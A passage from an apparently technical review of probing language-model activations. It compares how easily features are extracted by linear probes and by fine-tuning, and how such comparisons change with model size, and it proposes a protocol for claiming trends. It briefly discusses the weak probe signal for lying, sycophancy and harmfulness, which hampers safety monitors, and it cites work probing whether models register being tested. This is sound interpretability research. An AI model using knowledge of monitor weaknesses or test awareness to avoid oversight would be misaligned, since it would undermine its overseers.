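$$w = (C + \lambda I)^{-1}(m_{1} - m_{-1}),$$

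where $m_1$ and $m_{-1}$ are the class means, $C$ is the covariance of the training data and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is large, the matrix in brackets is almost $\lambda I$, and $w$ is proportional to the difference between the means. The classifier then simply assigns each input to the nearer mean. Xie, Yu and Deng (2019), in *A Matrix-Operation Fast Approximated Solution for Logistic Regression with Strong L2 Regularization*, obtain the corresponding limit for logistic regression, the kind of probe in the feature-strength study. With two classes of equal size, their limiting direction is again the difference between the class means.

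Now take a conflicting passage with $f = +1$ and $g = -1$, whose activation is $\mu + u - v$. Measured from the midpoint $\mu$, its score is proportional to

$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = \lVert u\rVert^2 - u\cdot v + v\cdot u - \lVert v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The cross terms cancel, so overlap between the two directions doesn't matter. If $u$ is the longer of the two, the score is positive and the probe gives $f$'s label. In the other conflicting cell, all the signs and the label implied by $f$ reverse, so the margin in favour of $f$ is the same. A feature's strength is therefore proportional to the squared length of its activation difference, $s_f \propto \lVert u\rVert^2$.

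For example, let $u = (3, 0)$ and $v = (1, 2)$. The probe's weights point along $(4, 2)$, and the conflicting passage lies at $(2, -2)$ from the midpoint. Its score is $4 \times 2 - 2 \times 2 = 4$, which equals $9 - 5$, the difference between the squared lengths of $u$ and $v$.

By the same argument, the direction of the correlation shouldn't matter. If the probe trains on the other two cells, its weights point along $u - v$, the test passages lie at $\pm(u + v)$, and the margin is the same. The probes behaved this way almost without exception, but the fine-tuned models did not. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Reversing the correlation also changed whether a model learned sycophancy or hedging. These changes usually occurred when the two features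 were more correlated in activation space, but many correlated pairs showed no such effect, and the researchers found no rule that would predict it. One number per feature therefore approximates the fine-tuning results well but can't fully explain them.

Real activations fit the formula only roughly, because features don't simply add up. Still, activation differences described the probe's strengths well, even for odd features such as the random string and the capital letters. Averaging favours features that run through the whole text. If a mark changes the vector of one token in a passage of 150, the average changes by only 1/150 as much, and the squared length of the change is 22,500 times smaller. The real loss is smaller, since later tokens can carry traces of the mark. Leetspeak and language, which affect nearly every token, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy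 and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which makes it harder to train a safety monitor on imperfect data.

Squared length also depends on the scale of the representation. Suppose $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$, so that $g$ has the larger squared length, 4 to 1. If another network stores the first coordinate at three times the scale, $f$ has the larger squared length, 9 to 4. Rescaling is an invertible linear map, so it leaves the V-information for linear probes unchanged. With a weak penalty, rescaling also doesn't change which feature the probe follows, because Rosasco's formula then divides each shift by the usual spread of the activations in its direction, which cancels the change of scale. The feature a linear probe follows can therefore depend on the strength of the penalty, which many papers mention only in an appendix.

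### Where fine-tuning disagrees

Across all 37 features, the strengths from the averaged probe and from fine-tuning have a Spearman correlation of only 0.63. At that correlation, a feature's rank typically differs by about nine places between the two methods, compared with about fifteen for random orderings. The margins of individual pairs agree even less, with a Pearson correlation of 0.52.

The researchers began with 21 features, on which the two rankings agreed at 0.87. Agreement dropped when they added trigger marks and safety-related features, where the methods disagree most. If they had stopped at 21, they could reasonably have concluded that a probe that takes little compute is a good guide to fine-tuning. There is no neutral way to sample features, so neither figure is a general measure of agreement between the two methods. The same caution applies to the correlations from Lovering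 and colleagues, whose targets were all grammatical.

Many features, especially the trigger marks, were much stronger under fine-tuning than expected from their averaged activations. The researchers could not establish why, but they guess that a fine-tuned model can use attention to find a single telling token, whereas averaging over the passage dilutes that token's signal.

The answer-token results fit this guess. Activation differences at that token had a correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for differences averaged over the passage. By the last token of the question, the model has already used attention to collect information from the passage, and the fine-tuned model produces its label from the same position. A probe at that position should therefore predict fine-tuning strength better than one that averages over the passage, even though both are linear and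 use the same frozen model.

The ranking also depends on which layer is probed. Most features kept roughly the same rank across layers, but language was strong in the early layers, dropped sharply in the middle and was strongest near the end. Whether a text argues for a position showed the opposite pattern, rising almost to the top in the middle layers. Lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom throughout.

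A smaller, separate experiment also found that a cue probes can read easily need not have a strong effect on a fine-tuned model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one version, negative reviews were usually in capitals and positive ones in lower case; in another, the two classes usually began with different speaker labels. When 99% of the training reviews had the cue, accuracy with and without it differed by 51 percentage points for capitals and 30 for speaker labels in Llama 3.2, and by 39 and 15 in Gemma 3. Probes could read the speaker labels easily, so probe accuracy did not predict the difference between the two cues. Singh calls the damage from speaker labels limited, which is a fair description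 of Gemma's 15-point gap but understates Llama's 30-point gap.

In Singh's account, the two cues differed in how much the direction of a probe for the cue overlapped with that of a probe for sentiment. The overlap stayed near zero for speaker labels and was much higher for capitals. Overlap cancels out of the formula for the averaged probe, so this may be another way fine-tuning differs from probing. But the overlap was measured during biased training, and learning to rely on capitals could itself have produced it. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

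### Changing the prompt and the passages

Since probes and fine-tuning respond to different things, an intervention that helps with one may do nothing for the other. The researchers tried naming a feature in the prompt. For numbers, they told the model to classify the passage by how many specific figures it used and ignore everything else. This moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where that feature had been losing. A few very strong features, such as leetspeak, had less influence when named. The averaged probe's results hardly changed, even though every token of the passage could attend to the instruction before it. Naming a feature apparently changed the model's answer much more than its representation of the text.

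Other prompts can change representations substantially. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a linear classifier to the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the answer "Yes" or "No" to simple questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. It cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. After a short exchange in which the user declared that it was "opposite day", the same classifier labelled the non-factual answers as factual. The researchers then trained a classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to find a direction that worked for both. In a longer conversation about whether the model is conscious, answers about consciousness still crossed the classifier's boundary, while answers to general science questions mostly did not.

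The two results are compatible. Lampinen and colleagues used activations at the answer, where a change in the intended reply would show up first, while the averaged probe used activations from the passage. They also fitted their classifier in one context and applied it in another, so a classifier trained in the second context might still have separated the answers. But their result rules out the general claim that a prompt does not change the representation.

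The feature-strength researchers also made the losing feature more intense. For lying, they replaced passages containing a false claim with passages in which every sentence was a dramatic falsehood. One passage attributes the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. A classifier trained on emotional lies against unemotional truths still labelled it "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, or about 270 to 1. On average, greater intensity moved the probe by 0.22 nats and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. Greater intensity moved the fine-tuned models by about 3.7 nats, and by 6.7 when the two features had been nearly tied. It changed the winner in 58% of those near-ties but did not overturn decisive results.

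Fine-tuning itself also makes near-ties unstable. In about 40% of the runs on closely matched features, the model gave nearly every input the same label. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature won. The difference between two similar strengths therefore poorly predicts the result of any single training run.

Counterexamples, which break the correlation directly, helped both methods. Their number mattered more than their share of the training set. Lovering and colleagues reported shares but kept the training set size fixed, so the number and the share rose together. The new result suggests that the number is the better quantity to compare across datasets of different sizes.

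The researchers also added one entire conflicting cell to the training data and tested on the remaining one. To teach the model to recognize code, for instance, they could add Spanish prose labelled as prose and test on English code. This moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the remaining cell right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically once the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, mostly when the intended feature was a safety-related behaviour such as lying.

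### The same rankings in other models

The best evidence that ease of extraction is a property of the feature comes from repeating the contests in other models. Averaged-probe rankings from Qwen3-1.7B correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. These models come from three developers, differ in their training text, and are up to 19 times as large as Qwen3-1.7B. Fine-tuning rankings also agreed closely across models, though less closely than the probe rankings. The table compares these figures with the agreement between methods.

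| Comparison | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Averaged probe in Qwen3-1.7B and in four other models | 0.98–0.99 |
| Fine-tuning in Qwen3-1.7B and in Qwen3-8B | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuning in Qwen3-1.7B and in OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning in Qwen3-1.7B and in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning in Qwen3-1.7B and in Qwen3-32B | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning in Qwen3-1.7B and answer-token probe in three other models | 0.86–0.89 |
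| Fine-tuning in Qwen3-1.7B and averaged probe in three other models | 0.65–0.71 |
| Fine-tuning and averaged probe, both in Qwen3-1.7B | 0.63 |

The probing method mattered more than the model. An answer-token probe in another developer's model predicted the results of fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B better than an averaged probe in Qwen3-1.7B itself did.

Across 37 features, a correlation of 0.98 means that a feature's rank typically differs by two places between the two rankings, while 0.82 means a difference of about six. The cross-model figures rest on only 100 pairs, an average of five or six comparisons per feature, and the intervals around the fine-tuning figures are wide. The write-up lists the cross-model comparison among the checks on the original 21 features but later reports it as covering all 37. This discrepancy matters because agreement between methods was much higher on the smaller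 set.

Changing the training format or objective made little difference. When the researchers put the task into a chat format, the same feature won in 91 of 100 pairs. When they taught the model two behaviours, such as cheerful and gloomy writing, which one it produced depended on the same feature the classifier had used, at least on pairs with a clear winner. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, selected the same winners on such pairs. With six correlated features instead of two, however, some of the agreement between probes and fine-tuning disappeared.

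Murray and colleagues found similar stability in the accidental habits of Tülu 3, whose versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same assistant-style fine-tuning data. They tested three habits, including unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian. All three versions had learned the habits to a significant degree, with no obvious trend by size, although the smallest was the most consistent. This evidence comes from the outputs of related models, so it shows that the same cues remained usable, but not that they were equally easy to extract.

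The largest change in the feature-strength study appeared in Qwen3.6-27B. When the researchers repeated the contests involving safety-related features, all of those features gained strength under fine-tuning. The gain was large for harmfulness and smaller for the others, most of which remained weak. Naming the feature in the prompt now worked well even for lying. The probe results again changed less. Because strengths are relative, these gains mean that the opposing features lost strength.

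Qwen3.6-27B differs from Qwen3-1.7B in architecture as well as size. *LongStraw* (2026) describes the larger model as having 64 layers, of which 48 use a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet and 16 use full attention, whereas Qwen3-1.7B uses attention in every layer. This difference can affect training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that a low-rank fine-tuning recipe written for ordinary transformers reached only a quarter of the layers that combine information across tokens, and that the model learned poorly until the researchers extended it to the rest. Full fine-tuning avoids that problem because it updates every weight. But the comparison still changes size, architecture and training history together, and any of them could have strengthened the safety features.

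### A property of the feature, or of similar models?

With a linear probe on averaged activations, it is reasonable to expect features to rank in nearly the same order in any two of these five models. The mathematical examples show that two features can change places, but the cross-model results contain hardly any such reversals.

The ranking could stay the same across models that represent lies very differently. By the formula for the averaged probe, it stays the same as long as the 37 activation differences keep the same order by length. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly preserves that order. Many larger changes would too, provided that leetspeak still moves the average activation much further than lying does.

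Chemists similarly call salt soluble and wax insoluble without naming the solvent, which works as long as everyone uses water. In petrol, wax dissolves and salt does not. The five models in the comparison may be as alike as five samples of water, since all are transformers trained to predict the next token on very large collections of text, much of it from the web. The Othello network, in which a stone's ownership was much easier to read than its colour, was trained on entirely different data.

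Part of the agreement may also come from the passages. Each contest used the same AI-written texts in every model, so if Haiku's hedged passages were unusually easy to recognize, hedging would look strong in all of them. Some features also alter far more of the text than others. Leetspeak changes tokens throughout a passage, while a single planted word changes only one or two. This difference would come more from the feature and the text than from anything the models had learned. Running the same contests in untrained copies of the models would help to separate these explanations. If the order barely changed, the text and the averaging would explain most of the agreement, whereas a very different order would suggest that it came from similar training.

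Even if the models agreed perfectly, the ranking would still depend on the classifier. In Qwen3-1.7B, the averaged probe and fine-tuning started from the same features, passages and pretrained weights, yet a feature's rank typically differed by nine places between the two methods. A claim such as "leetspeak is stronger than lying" should therefore name the method, though for models like these it can often leave out the model.

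## Comparing extractability across model sizes

Two features can keep the same order of extractability in every model of a family while the gap between them widens or narrows. The stable rankings therefore do not show whether a target feature becomes easier to extract, relative to a spurious one, as models grow. Testing this requires measuring both features at several model sizes, but larger models differ from smaller ones in several ways that affect the measurement.

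Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained linear probes on 11 language models to tell correct from incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Four of the models show how much changes at once:

| Model | Layers | Width | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 12 | 768 | 12th | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 36 | 1,280 | 36th | 0.84 |
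| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 17th | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 21st | 0.94 |

A linear probe has one weight per activation, so it grows with the model's width, which is the number of activations in each vector. Larger models are usually deeper too, and the best layer can move even when depth stays the same, as it does in Qwen2. Larger models have also learned more in pretraining. In the notation $\mathrm{MDL}(f;\ \phi,\ A,\ n)$, a new model changes the representation $\phi$ and, less visibly, the probe $A$, even if the researcher runs the same probing code.

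Whether extra width counts as a distortion depends on the purpose. A developer who wants a safety monitor benefits from a more accurate probe, whatever the reason. But someone who claims that larger models have learned to represent truth more clearly needs to show that the extra width would not have produced the same improvement without learning.

### What width gives a linear probe

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a linear classifier can divide a set of points. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation. The theorem applies to $p$ points in $N$ dimensions in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. $C(p,N)$ is the number of ways to label these points 0 or 1 so that some flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes.

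Now add a point. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ of the old labelings extend in two ways:

$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1).$$

Solving this and dividing by the $2^p$ possible labelings gives the fraction that a linear classifier can separate:

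$$\frac{C(p,N)}{2^p} = \frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $N-1$ heads in $p-1$ tosses of a fair coin. A bias term in effect gives the probe one extra dimension, so $N$ is then the width plus one.

In the earlier example with $a$ and $b$, the four inputs are the corners of a square, so $p = 4$ and $N = 3$, and the formula gives $14/16$. The two labelings that no line can separate are $ab$ and its opposite. Adding a third coordinate that puts the four points in general position would make all 16 labelings separable, even if that coordinate were random.

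For 1,538 points at width 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the fraction of labelings that are linearly separable is the probability of at most 768 heads in 1,537 fair coin tosses, which is exactly one half. At width 1,280, the width of GPT-2 Large, it is the probability of at most 1,280 heads. The expected number of heads is 768.5, with a standard deviation of about 20, so a linear probe on the larger model can fit almost any labels for these points, whatever the model has learned.

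The theorem concerns fitting training labels, not predicting new ones. If every example has its own random label, a probe of any width that fits the training set perfectly still predicts new examples at chance. Testing on new examples therefore removes much but not all of the problem. A probe can still do well on Hewitt and Liang's control task by memorizing, so selectivity could fall as models get wider even if they represent grammar equally well. A wider probe can also overfit the early blocks of the online code more easily, though how much this lengthens the code depends on the probe's penalty for large weights.

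### Decoding from untrained networks

Width can also help a probe with real features on new examples. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, consider an untrained network that computes $d$ random features of an input, each no larger than $K$. A probe has to recover $k$ numbers that describe the input, such as an object's position. Let $R$ be an upper limit on how complicated each number is, measured by a norm that is small for functions the random features can easily build. If

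$$d \;\ge\; \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ some linear readout recovers the numbers with an expected squared error of at most $\epsilon$. Given enough width, then, a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. The guaranteed width grows with $R^2$, so a quantity with three times the norm needs nine times the width. The result shows only that a good readout exists, not how many labels a probe needs to find it.

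To see whether this matters at realistic widths, they simulated points drawn from a square, passed the two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small network with between 4 and 1,024 units per layer. Linear decoding of the coordinates from the untrained network improved steadily with width. By about 100 units per layer, it was nearly perfect and no worse than decoding from a network trained to output the coordinates.

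They propose three further tests. Reverse predictivity measures the share of the representation's variance that a linear map from the coordinates can explain. Suppose a representation contains two coordinates and 98 unrelated activations, all with the same variance. A forward probe recovers the coordinates perfectly, but they explain only 2% of the variance. Spectral concentration tests whether the directions in which the representation varies most are linear functions of the coordinates. In the last test, they train a probe under one condition, here the middle of the square, and evaluate it under another, the edges.

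| Network with 1,024 units | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | $R^2$ at the edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, large weights penalized | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.79 | near 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Only reverse predictivity clearly separates the trained and untrained networks at this width. In the untrained network, spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024, and performance at the edges also approached that of the trained networks. The tests meant to correct for width therefore depend on width, so a comparison across sizes needs an untrained network at each size.

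Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image models on 20,000 cartoon scenes in two drawing styles, using probes for the positions of four people and two animals. Three of the models are different sizes of DINOv3, a family trained on unlabeled images.

| DINOv3 size | Width | Forward $R^2$, pretrained | Forward $R^2$, untrained | Reverse $R^2$, pretrained | Reverse $R^2$, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
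| S | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 0.023 |
| B | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| L | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.169 | 0.024 |

Linear decoding of position improved with model size, by 0.06 in the pretrained models and by 0.29 in the untrained ones, so pretraining contributed less at larger sizes. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since the pretrained models had little room to improve. Reverse predictivity, the share of a model's variance that goes with position, fell as the pretrained models got larger. A probe trained on one drawing style and tested on the other did about equally well at all three sizes. Whether larger models represent position better therefore depends on the test. The raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, gave a forward $R^2$ of 0.995, higher than any of the models.

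The untrained baseline also differs between features. On simpler images of a single face, the untrained DINOv3-B matched the pretrained model on face position, face size and skin colour, but failed on the shape of the eyes and mouth. Extra width may help much more with a large, obvious spurious feature than with a target that is a small detail.

Probes can also score highly on untrained language models. He et al. probed Pythia-6.9B on the task of working out which of two named people receives something. The probe was 92.8% accurate before the model had any training.

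The untrained control needs its own penalty on large probe weights. With the same penalty for both networks, the untrained DINOv3-B had a forward $R^2$ of 0.33. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty separately, it had 0.66. Its activations vary far less than those of the pretrained model, so its probe needs larger weights, and the shared penalty keeps them too small. Using the shared penalty would have made pretraining look much more important than it was.

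### Why a ratio does not cancel the problem

Relative extractability, the ratio of two code lengths, can have the same difficulties. If a larger model makes everything easier to read, both codes should get shorter, but dividing one length by the other does not cancel this improvement if both lengths include the same fixed number of bits.

In the earlier worked example, language took 230 bits and code 675, a ratio of 0.34, and each total included 100 bits for the opening block. Suppose a larger model cuts the bits beyond the opening block tenfold for both features, from 130 to 13 for language and from 575 to 57.5 for code. The totals become 113 and 157.5, and relative extractability rises to 0.72. Both features improved by the same factor beyond the opening block, but the fixed 100 bits make the target seem to have made up most of its disadvantage.

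These numbers are invented and come from no study, but the effect is general. A shared fixed cost pulls the ratio towards 1, and the pull gets stronger as the other bits shrink. If the spurious feature starts out easier, as developers usually fear, the result looks exactly like the trend they hope for. The effect is smaller with a smaller opening block, if the other bits stay the same:

| Opening block (bits) | Ratio, smaller model | Ratio, larger model |
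|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

In practice, the other bits would rise somewhat with a smaller opening block, because Alice would send more labels with a barely trained probe. The simplest remedy is to subtract the opening block's bits from both totals before dividing. Using the difference between the code lengths instead of their ratio doesn't help, because in this example the difference falls from 445 bits to 44.5.

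Wrong labels also add to the codelength, by an amount that better models can't reduce. If 2% of the labels are wrong at random, no probe can encode the full set of labels in fewer than about 0.14 bits per label, or 141 bits per thousand. If both features have such errors, the ratio again drifts towards 1 as models improve. If only the target has them, which is plausible when a program checks for Spanish and people judge honesty, the target's codelength stops shrinking while the other feature's continues to shrink, so the target seems to become relatively harder to extract. Unlike the bits spent on the opening block, the bits added by wrong labels increase with the size of the dataset. A researcher would have to estimate the error rate to subtract them, for example by having a sample of the data labelled again.

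### What studies of several sizes have found

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the most systematic study so far, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and one million labels. On many public safety datasets, the probes were almost perfect with just 32 labels or were still improving when the labels ran out. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement that someone served in the US Army and a false one that names the Marine Corps.

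They measured error as one minus AUROC. On true and false statements, with a million labels, it fell from 0.18 in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.056 in the 72-billion-parameter version, and it roughly followed a power law, $E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The other families and tasks also fitted power laws, each with its own $A$ and $\alpha$. If a target and a spurious feature both follow such laws, then

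$$\frac{E_{\text{spurious}}(N)}{E_{\text{target}}(N)} = \frac{A_{\text{spurious}}}{A_{\text{target}}}\; N^{\,\alpha_{\text{target}}-\alpha_{\text{spurious}}},$$

so the target gains on the spurious feature only if its exponent is larger. The exponents have to come from the same family. Doubling the size multiplied the error on true and false statements by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3, a difference that could easily hide or imitate one between two features.

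Comparisons across model sizes also depend on the number of labels. In Wu and Wei's fits, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to cover half the distance from chance to its lowest error, while the largest needed about 240. With 1,000 labels, a probe on the small model might be close to chance on both features, which would make them look equally hard. A gap that appears in the larger model could then come from the probe needing fewer labels, and not from a change in what the model represents. The better type of probe also depends on the number of labels. In Qwen2.5-32B, a linear probe on the last token was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and a larger probe that combines all layers and tokens was better with more.

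In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) come closer to comparing how the extractability of two features changes with model size. They probed 60 models for the difficulty of mathematics problems, using ratings based on how often people solved competition problems and ratings based on how often language models solved school-level ones. With each doubling of model size, the gap between the probe's correlation with the ratings and a perfect correlation shrank by about 3% for the human-based ratings, but by only 1.4% for the model-based ones.

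Human difficulty appears to become relatively easier to extract as models grow, but size accounts for only 40% of the variation in the logarithmic gap for the human ratings and 12% for the model-based ones. The two sets also contain different problems, and Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that the model-based ratings may be noisier. Noise would keep the gap for those ratings from shrinking below a certain level, which would flatten its trend. Lugoloobi and Russell also report the best result over all layers and several token positions, so a deeper model has more chances to score well.

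Other studies disagree about the shape of the trend. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. It reports a power law in model size and only minor differences between four families, unlike the large differences Wu and Wei found for their features. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the Pythia results jump between 410 million and 1 billion parameters and change little above that, so a line through all the sizes would wrongly suggest steady growth. That study used one fixed middle layer, so the small models might have contained the information in other layers.

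Two studies reduce the activations of every model to the same number of dimensions, so that every probe has the same number of weights. Cho and colleagues searched for the few directions most closely related to the labels. With three dimensions, AUROC still rose from 0.76 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-2 Medium, but it rose no further for GPT-2 Large. The match is still imperfect because the labels guide the choice of directions, and a wider model has more directions to choose from.

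Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, avoided that problem by choosing the directions from unlabelled text. They kept those in which the activations vary most, then trained probes to detect abstract concepts such as ambition. The accuracies below are for ambition at layer 15:

| Model | Width | 20 dimensions (%) | 40 (%) | 80 (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
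| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |

The larger model is ahead with all dimensions but behind with 20 or 80. The models come from different families, and layer 15 is relatively deeper in the smaller one, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. It does show that matching the number of dimensions can reverse which model is ahead. At each model's last layer, Llama is ahead with 40 dimensions or more.

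Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on randomized labels and tested them on the correct ones. Accuracy fell to about 50% in every model, which they take as evidence that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves. But a probe can't learn to predict the real labels from random ones, however many weights it has, so this control would give about 50% at any width and can't show whether wider models let a probe memorize more.

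The choice of layer can also favour one model over another. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations and found that the output of the last layer, the usual choice, was often not the best place to probe. Using it instead of the best location reduced accuracy more for less extensively pretrained models. Two of their image models, ViT and DINOv3, each have 307 million parameters. Probes on DINOv3 were more accurate than probes on ViT by an average of 13.8 percentage points at the last layer, but by 11.1 points when each model was probed at its best location. The candidate locations include the inside of a layer's feedforward block, which usually has more activations than the layer's output, so some of the accuracy gained by choosing the best location may come from width.

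The probe must also be retrained for each model. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-2 and applied it to GPT-2 Medium, where it reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium under the same procedure. A probe transferred from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 scored 0.50, which is chance. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates, unlike a base model and its fine-tuned version, which start from the same weights. The probes transferred poorly because their weights are specific to the model they were trained on, so the result doesn't show that correctness is harder to extract from either model.

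These studies control for different things:

| Study | Controlled or varied separately | Still tied to size |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wei | number of labels, wording, family, type of probe | width, depth, number of probe weights |
| Lugoloobi and Russell | number of labels, layer, token position | width, number of layers to choose from |
| Cho and colleagues | question, layer, probe dimensions | depth; instruction tuning, which only the models above a billion parameters had |
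| Abdelwahab and colleagues | sentence structure, layer, probe dimensions | depth and, in the comparison above, family |
| *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* | family, rule for choosing the layer | width, depth |

None of these comparisons gives the code lengths of a target and a spurious feature at each size.

### A protocol for claiming a trend

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether, as models grow, "contains code" becomes easier to extract relative to "is in Spanish". A defensible comparison would take these steps.

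1. **Measure both features afresh in every model, with new probes and identical texts.** Ratios from a small model, like those that stood in for GPT-2 Large in the reinforcement learning experiment, can't reveal a change with size. One pass of the texts through each model supplies the activations for every probe, so this step is cheap. The harder problem is finding enough sizes. If there were no trend, three sizes would still come out in increasing order one time in six, four sizes one time in 24, and seven sizes one time in 5,040. Of Wu and Wei's five families, only three had four or more suitable sizes.

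2. **Repeat the measurements on untrained copies of each model, and add a control task.** Several random initializations and a separately tuned penalty make the baseline more trustworthy. In the control task, memorizing should pay, as it does when each word keeps its random label. With three untrained copies per model, the number of passes quadruples. For image models this is a small expense: Kutluozen and colleagues could process 20,000 images with a pretrained and an untrained model in under three minutes. It will be a larger one for the biggest language models. Untrained copies show what width and architecture provide without learning, but not how a trained model uses its extra width.

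3. **Match the number of dimensions or the number of labels per probe weight.** Reducing every model to, say, 80 dimensions may discard a feature that is easy to read but contributes little variance. Keeping labels in proportion to weights avoids this. By Cover's formula, 2,562 labels at width 1,280 correspond to 1,538 at width 768. But code length depends on the number of labels, so this corrects one difference by introducing another. Running both versions, each over a range of label counts, shows whether the choice matters. The main cost is labelling, since few real features come with a million labels.

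4. **Sweep the layers, and choose among them on data that plays no part in the final test.** Testing the same number of evenly spaced layers in every model keeps deeper models from getting more chances. The two features may be easiest to read at different layers, so the researcher should report the ratio at each layer as well as the ratio of the two best results. A full sweep is expensive. Odonnat and colleagues found that one fixed location, a normalization step 60% of the way through, recovered 86% of the average gain from a full search in language models. That average may not hold for a particular feature.

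5. **Use several probe families.** A linear probe and a few nonlinear ones of increasing size would show whether a trend depends on the probe's capacity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does something similar for models that control robots, training probes of increasing width on both the real labels and shuffled ones. Nonlinear probes also gain weights as the model gets wider, so they need the same matching. With four model sizes, three untrained copies of each, ten layers, three probe families, two kinds of matching and two features, the researcher has 1,920 code lengths to compute, each of which requires a new probe for every block.

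6. **Fine-tune each model on data in which the two features agree, and test it where they conflict.** Probes and fine-tuning rank features differently, so a trend in one need not appear in the other. This is the most expensive step, because it means training the largest model several times: closely matched features can change places from one run to the next. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights is cheaper, but changes the procedure and perhaps the result. A researcher who can't afford the largest models will have a shorter trend for fine-tuning than for the probes.

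7. **Subtract the fixed costs, and claim a trend only if its sign survives.** The ratio should move in the same direction under both kinds of matching, at most layers, with each probe family and under fine-tuning, and by more than it varies between random seeds. It should also move differently from the ratio in the untrained copies if the claim is about what larger models have learned. This rule is strict, and it will sometimes reject a real trend. A trend that appears mainly under fine-tuning, like the gain of the safety-related features in Qwen3.6-27B, supports a claim about fine-tuning alone.
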